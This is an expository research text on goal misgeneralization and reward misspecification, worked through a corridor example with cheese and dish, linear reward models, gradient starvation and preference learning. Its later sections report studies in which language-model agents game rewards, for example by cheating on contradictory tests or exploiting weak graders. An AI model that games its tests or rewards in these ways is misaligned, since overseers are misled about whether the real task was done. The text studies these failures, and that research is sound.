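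In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five criteria for merging states. The strictest requires merged states to have the same rewards and transitions, while the loosest requires only that they share an optimal action. Q-learning on states merged by the loosest criterion can end in a suboptimal policy, but the other four preserve optimality. In the corridor's training level, the cheese's position never varies, so ignoring it satisfies all five criteria. Across both levels, ignoring it violates even the loosest, because the best action in cell 0 differs. Walsh and colleagues propose reusing a merging scheme from sample tasks on new ones, but warn that the retained variables may be insufficient when the samples are few or the new task is rare.

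### A planner with a default reward

The third run replaces Q-learning with a planner that already knows the dynamics of every level, including that either object ends the episode. The planner looks up rewards in a table with one entry for each full state and action, and entries without data hold a default value d. In the shifted level, every entry is d.

- With d = 0, all plans are worth 0 and the tie-break decides again.
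- With d = 0.1, the planner avoids both objects. Pacing about forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while reaching an object in five moves is worth only 0.41.
- With d = −0.1, it ends the episode as fast as possible. From cell 1 it goes to the dish and from cell −1 to the cheese.

The planner is competent in each case, and the default determines what it seeks. Putting both objects at −5 in training would change nothing, as in the first run.

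Some algorithms choose the default on purpose. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) assumes the maximum possible reward for every action it has not tried often enough. Its plan then either performs near-optimally or leads it to informative data, which replace the default. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent gets close to the best achievable average reward in polynomial time, but they assume that it always recognises which state it is in, which rules out aliasing. The agent also has to keep learning after the shift. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses a cautious default instead. In its gridworld, a designer writes a reward for a map without lava, and the robot later encounters a map with lava. The robot avoids the lava because it is uncertain about the written reward and plans to avoid risk.

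Training can determine the planner's goal only if the reward table shares entries across levels. If the reward table is indexed by the cell the agent enters, training records a reward of 1 for cell +5 and 0 elsewhere. The planner then heads for the dish in the shifted level, and it is more robustly competent than the agent that uses the 22-entry table. If the new level also swaps the effects of the two actions, the agent with the 22-entry table still chooses "right", moves left and reaches the cheese by accident, while the planner accounts for the swap and reaches the dish.

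Goal misgeneralization requires some way for training experience to determine behaviour in situations the agent has never met, but it does not require a neural network. The agent can merge states, or use a model that applies a learned reward to new states. In practice, the most common way is to use features that many states share.

### Networks that merge states during training

A designer merged the states in the 22-entry table, but a network can merge states by itself, even when its input contains everything it needs to tell them apart. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent sees its location and whether it holds the key, and reaching the door pays 1 with the key and 0 without. It always starts near the left end, so once it has learned the best route, it always holds the key in the right-hand part of the corridor,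 where location alone then predicts the reward. If the network drops the key from its internal representation, the value it assigns to a location is an average over the states with and without the key, weighted by how often the policy visits each. In the right-hand part, the states without the key have zero weight. An agent that relies on location will therefore head for the door even if it starts near the door without the key.

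Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*, because the agent's own route creates the correlation. They trained networks in three gridworlds, including a version of the key corridor. With PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, performance on unfamiliar routes first rose and then fell as the agent committed to one path. DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, stayed optimal on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. When they cut its store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000 in one of the gridworlds, DQN's performance deteriorated too. Both methods share parameters across states, so sharing allows the failure but does not guarantee it. Suau also finds that PPO-style updates avoid the failure if they use an action's advantage over the average for its merged group instead of its raw value. If a state-action pair makes up 99 per cent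 of its group, its advantage is multiplied by 0.01, which gives rare, informative cases more influence when batches are small.

Suau and colleagues argue that tables avoid policy confounding because anyone who merges states in a table normally does so before learning starts. They are right about policy confounding, but the 22-entry table shows that merging states beforehand can still build in a proxy if the choice of which states to merge is based only on the training levels.

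Shared features generalize much further than across one missing variable. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that none of the 108 agents had encountered. A table with one row per object, trained on the red cross, would hold only initial values for the other 23. In the networks, training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another. Initial values still affect a network's outputs, but training on some inputs can change the outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to output high values everywhere and trained them on a handful of points. The outputs away from those points also changed, and very differently from one network to the next.

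### Exact optimality and full coverage

Tabular Q-learning converges to exactly optimal values, and so rules out a wrong goal in any state, if the learner tries every state-action pair infinitely often and the table has a separate entry for each pair. Unless both conditions hold, a wrong goal is not necessarily an approximation error that more training would remove. In the first run, the learner tried 20 of the 2,662 entries, and it could never have tried them all because no amount of exploration within the training level can move the cheese. Its policy was exactly optimal wherever it had data, but its behaviour elsewhere depended on the initial values. In the second run, the table merged states, and a learner with such a table can visit both levels forever and still have the dish-walker as its optimum.

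That combination is feasible in a corridor but in almost no other environment. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow 2¹⁶⁹ wall layouts, about 7 × 10⁵⁰, not counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Any learner that can handle a new maze of this kind must be using something it learned from the mazes it has seen.

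## How linear reward models divide weight between correlated features

A simple way to carry learning from one state to another is to describe states by a few features and predict the reward as a weighted sum of them. In the corridor, give every move two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the move enters the cheese's cell and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for the dish. The model predicts

r̂ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

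A planner that knows the dynamics can use this reward prediction in any level, including levels where the cheese and the dish are in different places. In those levels, the planner's goal depends entirely on how training divides the weight between the two features.

### The even split

In the training level, the move that reaches the two objects has x = (1,1) and a reward of 1. Every other move has x = (0,0) and a reward of 0, which the model predicts correctly with any weights. The model therefore fits the training data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1,0) express the intended reward, and (0,1) express the proxy. The weights (5,−4) fit equally well, although they assign a reward of −4 to reaching a dish alone.

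Gradient descent on the squared error picks one of these solutions. With learning rate η, each step on the informative move is

w ← w + η(1 − w·x)x

Both features are 1, so both weights grow by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal and stop at (½,½). The model then assigns ½ to a cheese alone and ½ to a dish alone, so the planner goes to whichever is nearer.

The argument extends to any number of features. Every step adds a multiple of some training example's feature vector, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to all the data, as *Direction Matters* (2020) points out. In the corridor that direction is (1,−1), which shifts weight from the dish to the cheese. Among the weights that fit the data, gradient descent ends at those closest to the starting point, a result that the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022)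 gives for linear regression. If the weights start at zero, this is the *minimum-norm* solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives its closed form as Xᵀ(XXᵀ)†Y, where the rows of X are the feature vectors, Y holds the rewards and † marks the pseudo-inverse. With one informative example, whose feature vector is x and whose reward is 1, the formula reduces to x/‖x‖².

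### A larger feature takes more of the weight

Now suppose the dish feature is 3 when the dish is present, perhaps because of a choice of units. The informative move has x = (1,3), and the minimum-norm solution is (1,3)/10 = (0.1, 0.3). The model assigns a reward of 0.1 to a lone cheese and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to a lone dish.

A feature three times as large as the other contributes nine times as much to the value. The larger feature produces a larger gradient during training, which gives it a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by the feature's size when it makes a prediction. If the dish feature has size k and the other feature has size 1, the dish's share of the value is k²/(1+k²).

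With γ = 0.9, an object loses a tenth of its value for each extra step. The planner chooses the cheese only if it is at least 21 steps nearer than the dish, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 1/9 at n = 21. The corridor is too short for that, so with the objects at opposite ends, the planner goes to the dish from every cell, even the one next to the cheese.

Repeating a feature has the same effect as enlarging it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese. A linear model with these seven inputs would give each a weight of 1/7, so a dish alone would be worth 0.86 and a cheese alone 0.14. This is only an analogy because their agents were convolutional networks, but the effect they found was in the same direction.

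Features in a deep network have no fixed scale, so the nearest equivalent is how easily the network can extract a feature from its input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this *availability* and distinguishes it from *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the training label. Its experiments use synthetic datasets with two hidden features that vary in availability and predictivity, and measure how much a network over-relies on the more available but less predictive one. In the corridor, the two features are equally predictive, so only a difference in availability can make the network rely more on one than the other.

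### Penalties and starting weights

Other fitting methods divide the weight differently. The table compares them for x = (1,3).

| Fitting method | Weights (cheese, dish) | Value of lone cheese | Value of lone dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 1 | (0.091, 0.273) | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Smallest L1 norm | (0, 0.333) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
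| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A ridge penalty adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error. The solution is x/(‖x‖² + λ), so the penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion and leaves the ratio of nine unchanged. An L1 penalty is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|. Fitting the reward through the dish alone gives a sum of 1/3, and fitting it through the cheese alone gives 1, so all the weight goes to the dish. If the two features have the same scale, every split with non-negative weights gives the same sum, so the L1 penalty doesn't determine the split.

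A small change to the model can produce a similar concentration without a penalty. In a *diagonal linear network*, each weight is a product of trainable numbers, for instance w₁ = u₁², so its growth is proportional to its current size as well as to its feature. If both weights start at one millionth and x = (1,3), the dish's weight has three times the relative growth rate of the cheese's, and it reaches about 1/3 while the cheese's weight is still about 0.00007. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes training from such small weights as alternating phases, in which the network typically activates one new feature and then adjusts all the active ones together. In the corridor, training ends after the dish is activated, because no error remains to activate the cheese. The survey on implicit bias reports that larger starting weights move such networks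 from L1-like towards L2-like solutions.

The last two rows of the table show how long the starting weights can affect the result. Gradient descent corrects only the error in the prediction and leaves the weights' component in the orthogonal direction unchanged. A model that starts at (1,0) already fits, so its weights stay the same. A model that starts at (0, 1/3), having learned earlier to value dishes, also fits, so it keeps the proxy however long it trains. A ridge penalty would slowly remove the effect of the starting weights, because its optimum does not depend on them.

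### Rare examples that separate the features

Return to equal scales, and let a share α of the informative examples show the dish alone with a reward of 0. The average loss is

L(w) = ½(1−α)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½αw₂²

For any α above zero, its only minimum is (1,0), the intended reward. The speed at which gradient descent gets there follows from a short derivation for this two-weight model; it is not a published theorem about reinforcement learning. The curvature of the loss is the matrix with rows (1−α, 1−α) and (1−α, 1). Its eigenvalues add up to 2−α and multiply to α(1−α), so for small α they are close to 2 and α/2. The first belongs approximately to the shared direction (1,1), the second to the separating direction (1,−1). Starting from zero, the weights are approximately

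w₁ = 1 − ½e^(−αt/2) − ½e^(−2t)

w₂ = ½e^(−αt/2) − ½e^(−2t)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The two rates differ by a factor of 4/α, which is 400 at α = 0.01.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights cover 90% of the distance along the shared direction in about 10 steps, but take about 4,600 steps to do so along the separating direction. In between, they sit near (½,½). The mean squared error has by then fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0025, although the model still assigns a value of ½ to a lone dish. Stopping training at this point because the average error is low would leave half the weight on the proxy.

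At equal scales this error affects only the choice between a near dish and a more distant cheese, because w₁ exceeds w₂ as soon as the separating examples have any effect. Tripling the dish feature makes matters worse. The two rates become about 10 and 0.9α, a ratio of about 1,100 at α = 0.01, and the model begins near values of 0.1 for the cheese and 0.9 for the dish. With a learning rate of 0.02, which keeps the fast direction's progress per step the same as before, it takes about 3,300 steps before a cheese is worth as much as a dish at the same distance. (The thresholds in α that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found come from networks that gather their own data, and this calculation does not predict them.)

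If a ridge penalty is present, even unlimited training leaves some weight on the dish. Adding ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss gives a solution in which

w₂/w₁ = λ/(α + λ)

At λ = α = 0.01, the weights settle at about (0.66, 0.33). The penalty is tiny compared with the shared evidence, but it is as large as the evidence that separates the two features.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives a more general version of both effects. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training, and with squared error the remaining error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. The paper analyses a linear network on data that fall into clusters, most of which share a shortcut feature. The directions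 of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

The shortcut also keeps more influence after convergence. When the cluster centres are orthogonal, the final weight on cluster k's direction has size

πₖm / (V + πₖm²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and V = 0.1. A cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 5 per cent gets 0.33. With no variance, both would get 1. The variance sits in the formula where a ridge penalty would, and it likewise does the most damage to directions with little data behind them. The proofs cover linear networks, but in experiments on image datasets with larger networks, including ResNet-18, shortcut labels were also less predictive and more available than the true ones.

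### Gradient starvation

When a linear model is trained with squared error, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the others. This is not true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With cross-entropy, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. In a two-class problem, this probability is 0.5 at the start, but it falls to 0.007 once one feature has pushed the model's raw output (the logit) to 5 in favour of the right label. Any other feature in that example then receives almost no gradient from it.

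*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. Its setting has one feature in every example of a class and a second in only a share of them, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition for wide networks. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data, and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

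dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves (Theorem 2) that when a small coupling links two features, strengthening the stronger one weakens the network's response to the other. The proof assumes a linearised network, two classes and two features.

In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved, interlocking classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was sufficient, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

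The same paper proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared logits. This discourages extreme confidence, so examples keep supplying gradient for other features. On a version of the MNIST digits where colour predicts the label in training and mostly predicts the opposite in testing, test accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On coloured images without digits, it did as badly as the ordinary network but with less confidence, and when a digit was present, the digit's shape usually outweighed the colour.

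Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40 to 83 per cent in predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, where blond men were 0.85 per cent of the training data. These figures partly reflect tuning, because the settings in the digit experiment were chosen with access to the test environment and four separate settings were tuned in the photograph experiment. Lim and colleagues show that shortcut features can still dominate the decision boundary under this penalty. The penalty could not help in the corridor with α = 0, since every w with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives the same output on every training example and so incurs the same penalty.

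Starvation is not always harmful. If the strong feature remains reliable after training, ignoring the weak ones protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young trained their maze agents on a correct reward, so the agents have no separate reward model, but nearly the same algebra describes what they learned to pursue. Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which each cell is a wall with probability 0.2, and the agent sees the whole maze as a 128 × 128 pixel image. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other move, and episodes last at most 200 steps. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps and has one goal object, with a fixed colour and shape.

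Brown and Young trained one agent in a single stage on each of the 12 possible goals, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on each of eight second goals, which added 96 agents. The empirical analysis used these 108 agents. For the modelling, they added 190 agents whose mazes also contained a worthless distractor object, bringing the total to 298. The 24 test objects form 276 pairs, each with its own test environment, and each agent played 100 episodes in every environment.

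Brown and Young predicted held-out choices using scores from the Elo system for rating chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent will choose one over the other. The predictions were 89.7 per cent accurate, excluding near-ties, where the agent's choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Their model of how training produces these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a vector w of ten numbers. An object with feature vector φ (a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere) has the value φ·Sw. The *saliency matrix* S sets how strongly training affects each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The model then simulates gradient ascent on the probability of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for randomness with weight τ, which stops the goal's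 value from rising past 1/τ. Without distractors, a stage of training that starts at w₀ and runs to convergence ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is a projection, because training moves the weights by the shortest route to the set of weights that give the goal the value 1/τ. With w₀ = 0, τ = 1, φ = (1,1) and no saliency differences, the learned weights are (½,½). If S instead has 1 and 3 on its diagonal, the weights are (0.1, 0.3), which give a lone cheese the value 0.1 and a lone dish the value 0.9. These values match those in the regression, where feature scale has the same effect as saliency does here.

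The scales here are fitted to the agents' behaviour. The diagonal of SSᵀ, which corresponds to squared scale, is 8.9 for the cross shape, about 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. Under the formula, with the full fitted matrix and w₀ = 0, an agent trained on a red cross should attach about 67 per cent of the value to the shape, and one trained on a red diamond only 44 per cent. Likewise, the real red-cross agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the real red-diamond agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

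The formula also explains why earlier goals persist. With equal saliencies and τ = 1, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of ½ each. A red cross is then already worth ½ because it is red, so training on it adds only the remaining ½, split equally between red and cross. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross, so the first goal's shape is still worth twice as much as the second's. Reversing the training order swaps the values of the two shapes. If the first goal is a blue diamond instead, the two goals share no features, and all four features end at ½ in either order.

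The experiments support this. Shared features gained value and limited learning of the new goal's other feature, an effect Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. When the goals shared no feature, reversing their order had no strong effect.

Brown and Young measured the model's fit by the average divergence between predicted and observed choice frequencies, where 0 is a perfect fit. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that considers only the last stage and 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that ignores the order of the stages scored 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. When they fitted the model to single-stage agents alone, it still predicted two-stage agents far better than guessing did, scoring 0.185 compared with 0.378.

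Assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values makes the fit measurably worse. The best additive values, fitted separately to each agent, leave a divergence of 0.125, while fitting an independent score for every object lowers it to 0.092. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages.

Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, and argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that changing only the seed could change an agent's preference. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of a maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agents had seemed to prefer colour to shape. The agents learned to detect the goal through a particular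 colour channel of the image, and which channel was arbitrary. A random start has the same effect in the linear model, because any initial difference between w₁ and w₂ survives training when the features are equal in scale and always vary together. Brown and Young's averages over many agents are therefore safer evidence than any single agent's preferences.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The regression assumed that someone supplies the reward for each training move. Often a designer can only say which of two behaviours is better, and a model infers the reward from such comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how this goes wrong in simulated robots. Their reward model r̂ is a neural network. It adds up predicted rewards along each trajectory and assumes that a person prefers trajectory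 B to trajectory A with probability

exp(r̂(B)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))]

*Reward misidentification* means that a reward model has low error on new comparisons, but a policy that maximises its learned reward does badly on the true reward.

Because the preferences came from a known true reward, Tien and colleagues could measure the damage. They fitted each model to 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three seeds each.

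| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy did (45 against 3.4 in the reaching task). Optimisation had therefore succeeded, and the policies were bad because the learned reward was wrong.

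In most of the feeding robot's data, the spoon approaches the mouth from in front, so the signed difference between their positions falls along with the distance. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference keeps falling while the distance grows. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help, because the true reward depends partly on the signed difference.

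In the reaching task, the failure came from an irrelevant input, joint speed. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a slightly positive slope. Because the policy could make speed very large, this small weight was enough to make the robot fold its arm and spin far faster than in any training trajectory. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs.

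Errors in the stated preferences made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so hiding the food impaired reward learning rather than the robot's ability to carry out the task.

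More data and larger models did not solve the scratching task, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, and performance got worse. They chose the three tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the success rates do not indicate how common the problem is.

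Later work discusses the same fault under several names. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion and connects it with goal misgeneralization, since an agent trained on the confused reward can pursue the wrong goal coherently. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the factors in a language model's response that should affect its reward from those that should not, such as length, and to base the reward on the factors that should. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first isolates the variables that reflect real preferences and then trains the reward model only on them. In the corridor with α = 0, such methods cannot determine from the training data which feature is intended, because swapping the names of the two features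 leaves the data unchanged.

The reason behind a preference can provide extra information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models soon stop improving as they get more data, because the added examples reinforce the misleading features. The paper's method, which uses stated reasons to identify the relevant feature, kept improving and still worked when three quarters of the reasons were missing.

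*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a misleading feature. It studies models in which a weighted sum of core and spurious features determines how likely each response is. It builds on theory from earlier that year, which shows that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited preference data from the same distribution. This reliance arises if the spurious features predict the preferred response directly or correlate with core features that do.

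In the corridor, a tie would be a pair of moves, one to a lone dish and one to an empty cell, labeled "equally good". It serves the same purpose as the α examples. The update a tie makes to the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap in value that the model wrongly assigns between the two moves. The update therefore shrinks with the error and is zero when the model is already indifferent. Moya and colleagues prove that, under a Gaussian assumption and for small changes to the weights, choosing the ties with the largest gaps is the best selection rule that uses only the gaps. In experiments on models up to large language models, their selection rules matched the effect of random selection with fewer ties. They make the ties by applying a known transformation that changes the misleading feature and leaves quality approximately intact, so someone must already suspect which feature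 is misleading.

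## Shift from a changed environment and shift from a changed policy

A reward model that assigns ½ to a lone dish does no harm until the agent comes across a lone dish. Whether that happens depends on the occupancy measure, which is fixed by the distribution ρ of starting states, the transition probabilities p and the policy π. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard equation that ties them together. With the normalisation used so far, it reads

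d(s) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ μ_π(s′,a′) p(s|s′,a′)

μ_π(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s)

where d(s) is the total occupancy of state s and the sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The first term counts episodes that start in s, and the second counts arrivals from other states. For the right-walking policy, this gives 0.1 for cell 0 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for cell 1, as before.

The distribution of visited states can therefore shift because ρ or p changes while the policy stays the same (an *exogenous shift*), or because the policy changes while the environment stays the same (a *policy-induced shift*).

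Moving the cheese to −5 is an exogenous shift. The state includes the cheese's position, so the move changes only the initial-state distribution ρ. The right-walking policy now visits five new states, with the same occupancies as before. Icy floors or swapped controls would instead change the transition dynamics p.

In an example of policy-induced shift, the cheese and the dish stay together at +5, and a closed door separates cells −1 and −2. Behind the door, in cell −3, is a second dish without cheese. The agent has a third action, which opens the door from cell −1, and it maximises a frozen proxy that gives a reward of 1 for reaching either dish. The base policy walks right, never opens the door, and gets a return of 0.656 under both rewards. A stronger agent steps left, opens the door and reaches the second dish on its fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 under the proxy and 0 under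 the intended reward. This level was already distinguishing by the earlier definition, but the base policy's data contain no evidence of it.

### Which shifts bring correcting data

Suppose the stronger agent still receives the true reward and is still learning. Its first trip through the door brings 0 where it expected 1, and after enough such trips the agent turns back to the right. The mistake itself produces the missing data. With a frozen reward model, the same trip brings another 1, so further experience only confirms the error. If the policy is frozen, the agent can collect any number of zeros without changing course. (An imitator that drifts off its expert's path also causes a policy-induced shift, and it has no reward signal to pull it back.)

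Even training on the true reward corrects only behavior that the agent tries. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models to act in small gridworlds, using an observed reward for training and a hidden reward to measure what the designer intended. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and gets observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Full laps would have earned roughly 50 under either reward, but the models never sampled them. In another gridworld, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unwanted behavior but did not prevent it.

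Correcting the reward may also change behavior only superficially. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies models trained on coding tasks with a flawed test as the reward. It reports that an accurate reward suppressed open exploitation, but that exploitation quickly returned when training went back to the flawed reward.

An agent can't collect data on an exogenous shift during training, because its actions can't cause the shift, just as nothing it does in the maze can move the cheese. The designer has to either train it on levels with the cheese in other places or let it keep learning from the true reward after deployment and accept the reward lost before it adapts.

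### Capability as a cause of shift

In the door example, the agent opened the door on the first attempt. Suppose instead that only one of many grips on the handle works, and that each attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise wastes a step. The door is the same for every agent, so q measures the policy's skill. Once the door is open, the dish is two moves away and worth 0.9. The value V of standing at the closed door and trying until it opens satisfies V = 0.9[0.9q + (1−q)V], so the route through the door is worth 0.9V = 0.729q/(0.1 + 0.9q) from cell 0.

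| Skill q | Proxy return through the door | Better route under the proxy | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.521 | right, 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 0.4 | 0.634 | right, 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 | 0.663 | door, 0.663 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.729 | door, 0.729 | 0 |

The two routes are equally good at q ≈ 0.47. As skill passes that point, the proxy return rises smoothly, but the intended return drops abruptly from 0.656 to 0. Someone who tested agents only up to q = 0.4 would have seen no sign of this drop.

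Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported abrupt drops of this sort in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They varied agents' capability by changing network size, action-space resolution, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply at a threshold where the behaviour changed qualitatively. In one traffic simulation, where average speed was again the proxy for short commutes, agents with small networks let a car merge onto a highway. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. Because such thresholds make monitoring difficult, they also proposed detecting aberrant policies as a separate task.

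Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from language models, and it suggests that training and model size have different effects. Exploitation fairly consistently increases with more reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao found no such gap between observed and hidden reward before training and a clear one afterward, though their untrained models scored near the floor on everything and so had little skill to use for exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and links reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of exploitation.

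The effect of model size is mixed. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 in a run that had not fully converged. The larger model did better by the designer's standard, but its observed reward still exceeded its hidden reward by about 15. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained against a weak automatic grader. Larger models scored higher with a panel of stronger graders, but the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger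 models exploited the reward less, but the lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design and clean data, was still 11.9 per cent.

Studies of commercial models give conflicting results on whether more capable models exploit proxies more often. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. All the models they tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. Some of the gap between visible and hidden scores reflects lack of skill rather than pursuit of the tests, because it includes programs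 whose parts fail to work together. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews these and other studies and calls the results on frequency mixed, but concludes that more capable models exploit proxies in more sophisticated ways.

The 2022 finding therefore doesn't show that stronger agents generally do worse on the true reward. In several of the newer experiments, the true score rises with size, though the proxy still overstates it. The door example allows for both outcomes, because extra skill also helps an agent fetch cheese as long as no higher-reward dish is within reach.

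### When the policy changes the environment itself

So far ρ and p have not depended on the policy. A recommendation system can change what its users like, though, and a self-driving car can change how pedestrians behave. Mandal and colleagues call this setting *performative reinforcement learning*. Deploying π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Write V(π′; M(π)) for the return of a policy π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π is *performatively stable* if

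π ∈ argmax over π′ of V(π′; M(π))

In words, π is optimal in the environment that its deployment produces, so retraining there cannot improve it. A *performatively optimal* policy maximises V(π; M(π)), so the maximisation accounts for the policy's effect on the environment.

A stable policy can differ from the optimal one even with a single state. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, where a policy that chooses a with probability θ sets the reward for a to ½ − εθ and the reward for b to ½ + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a with probability ¼ is optimal and gives ½ + ε/8, but it isn't stable, because b then has the higher reward and a retrained agent would stop choosing a.

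Whether a policy is stable also depends on the reward used to train it. Suppose the agent always walks to +5, and the household notices and moves the cheese to −5 to protect it. If the agent was trained on the dish reward, its policy is still optimal under that reward and is therefore stable. Retraining has converged, but the intended return is 0.

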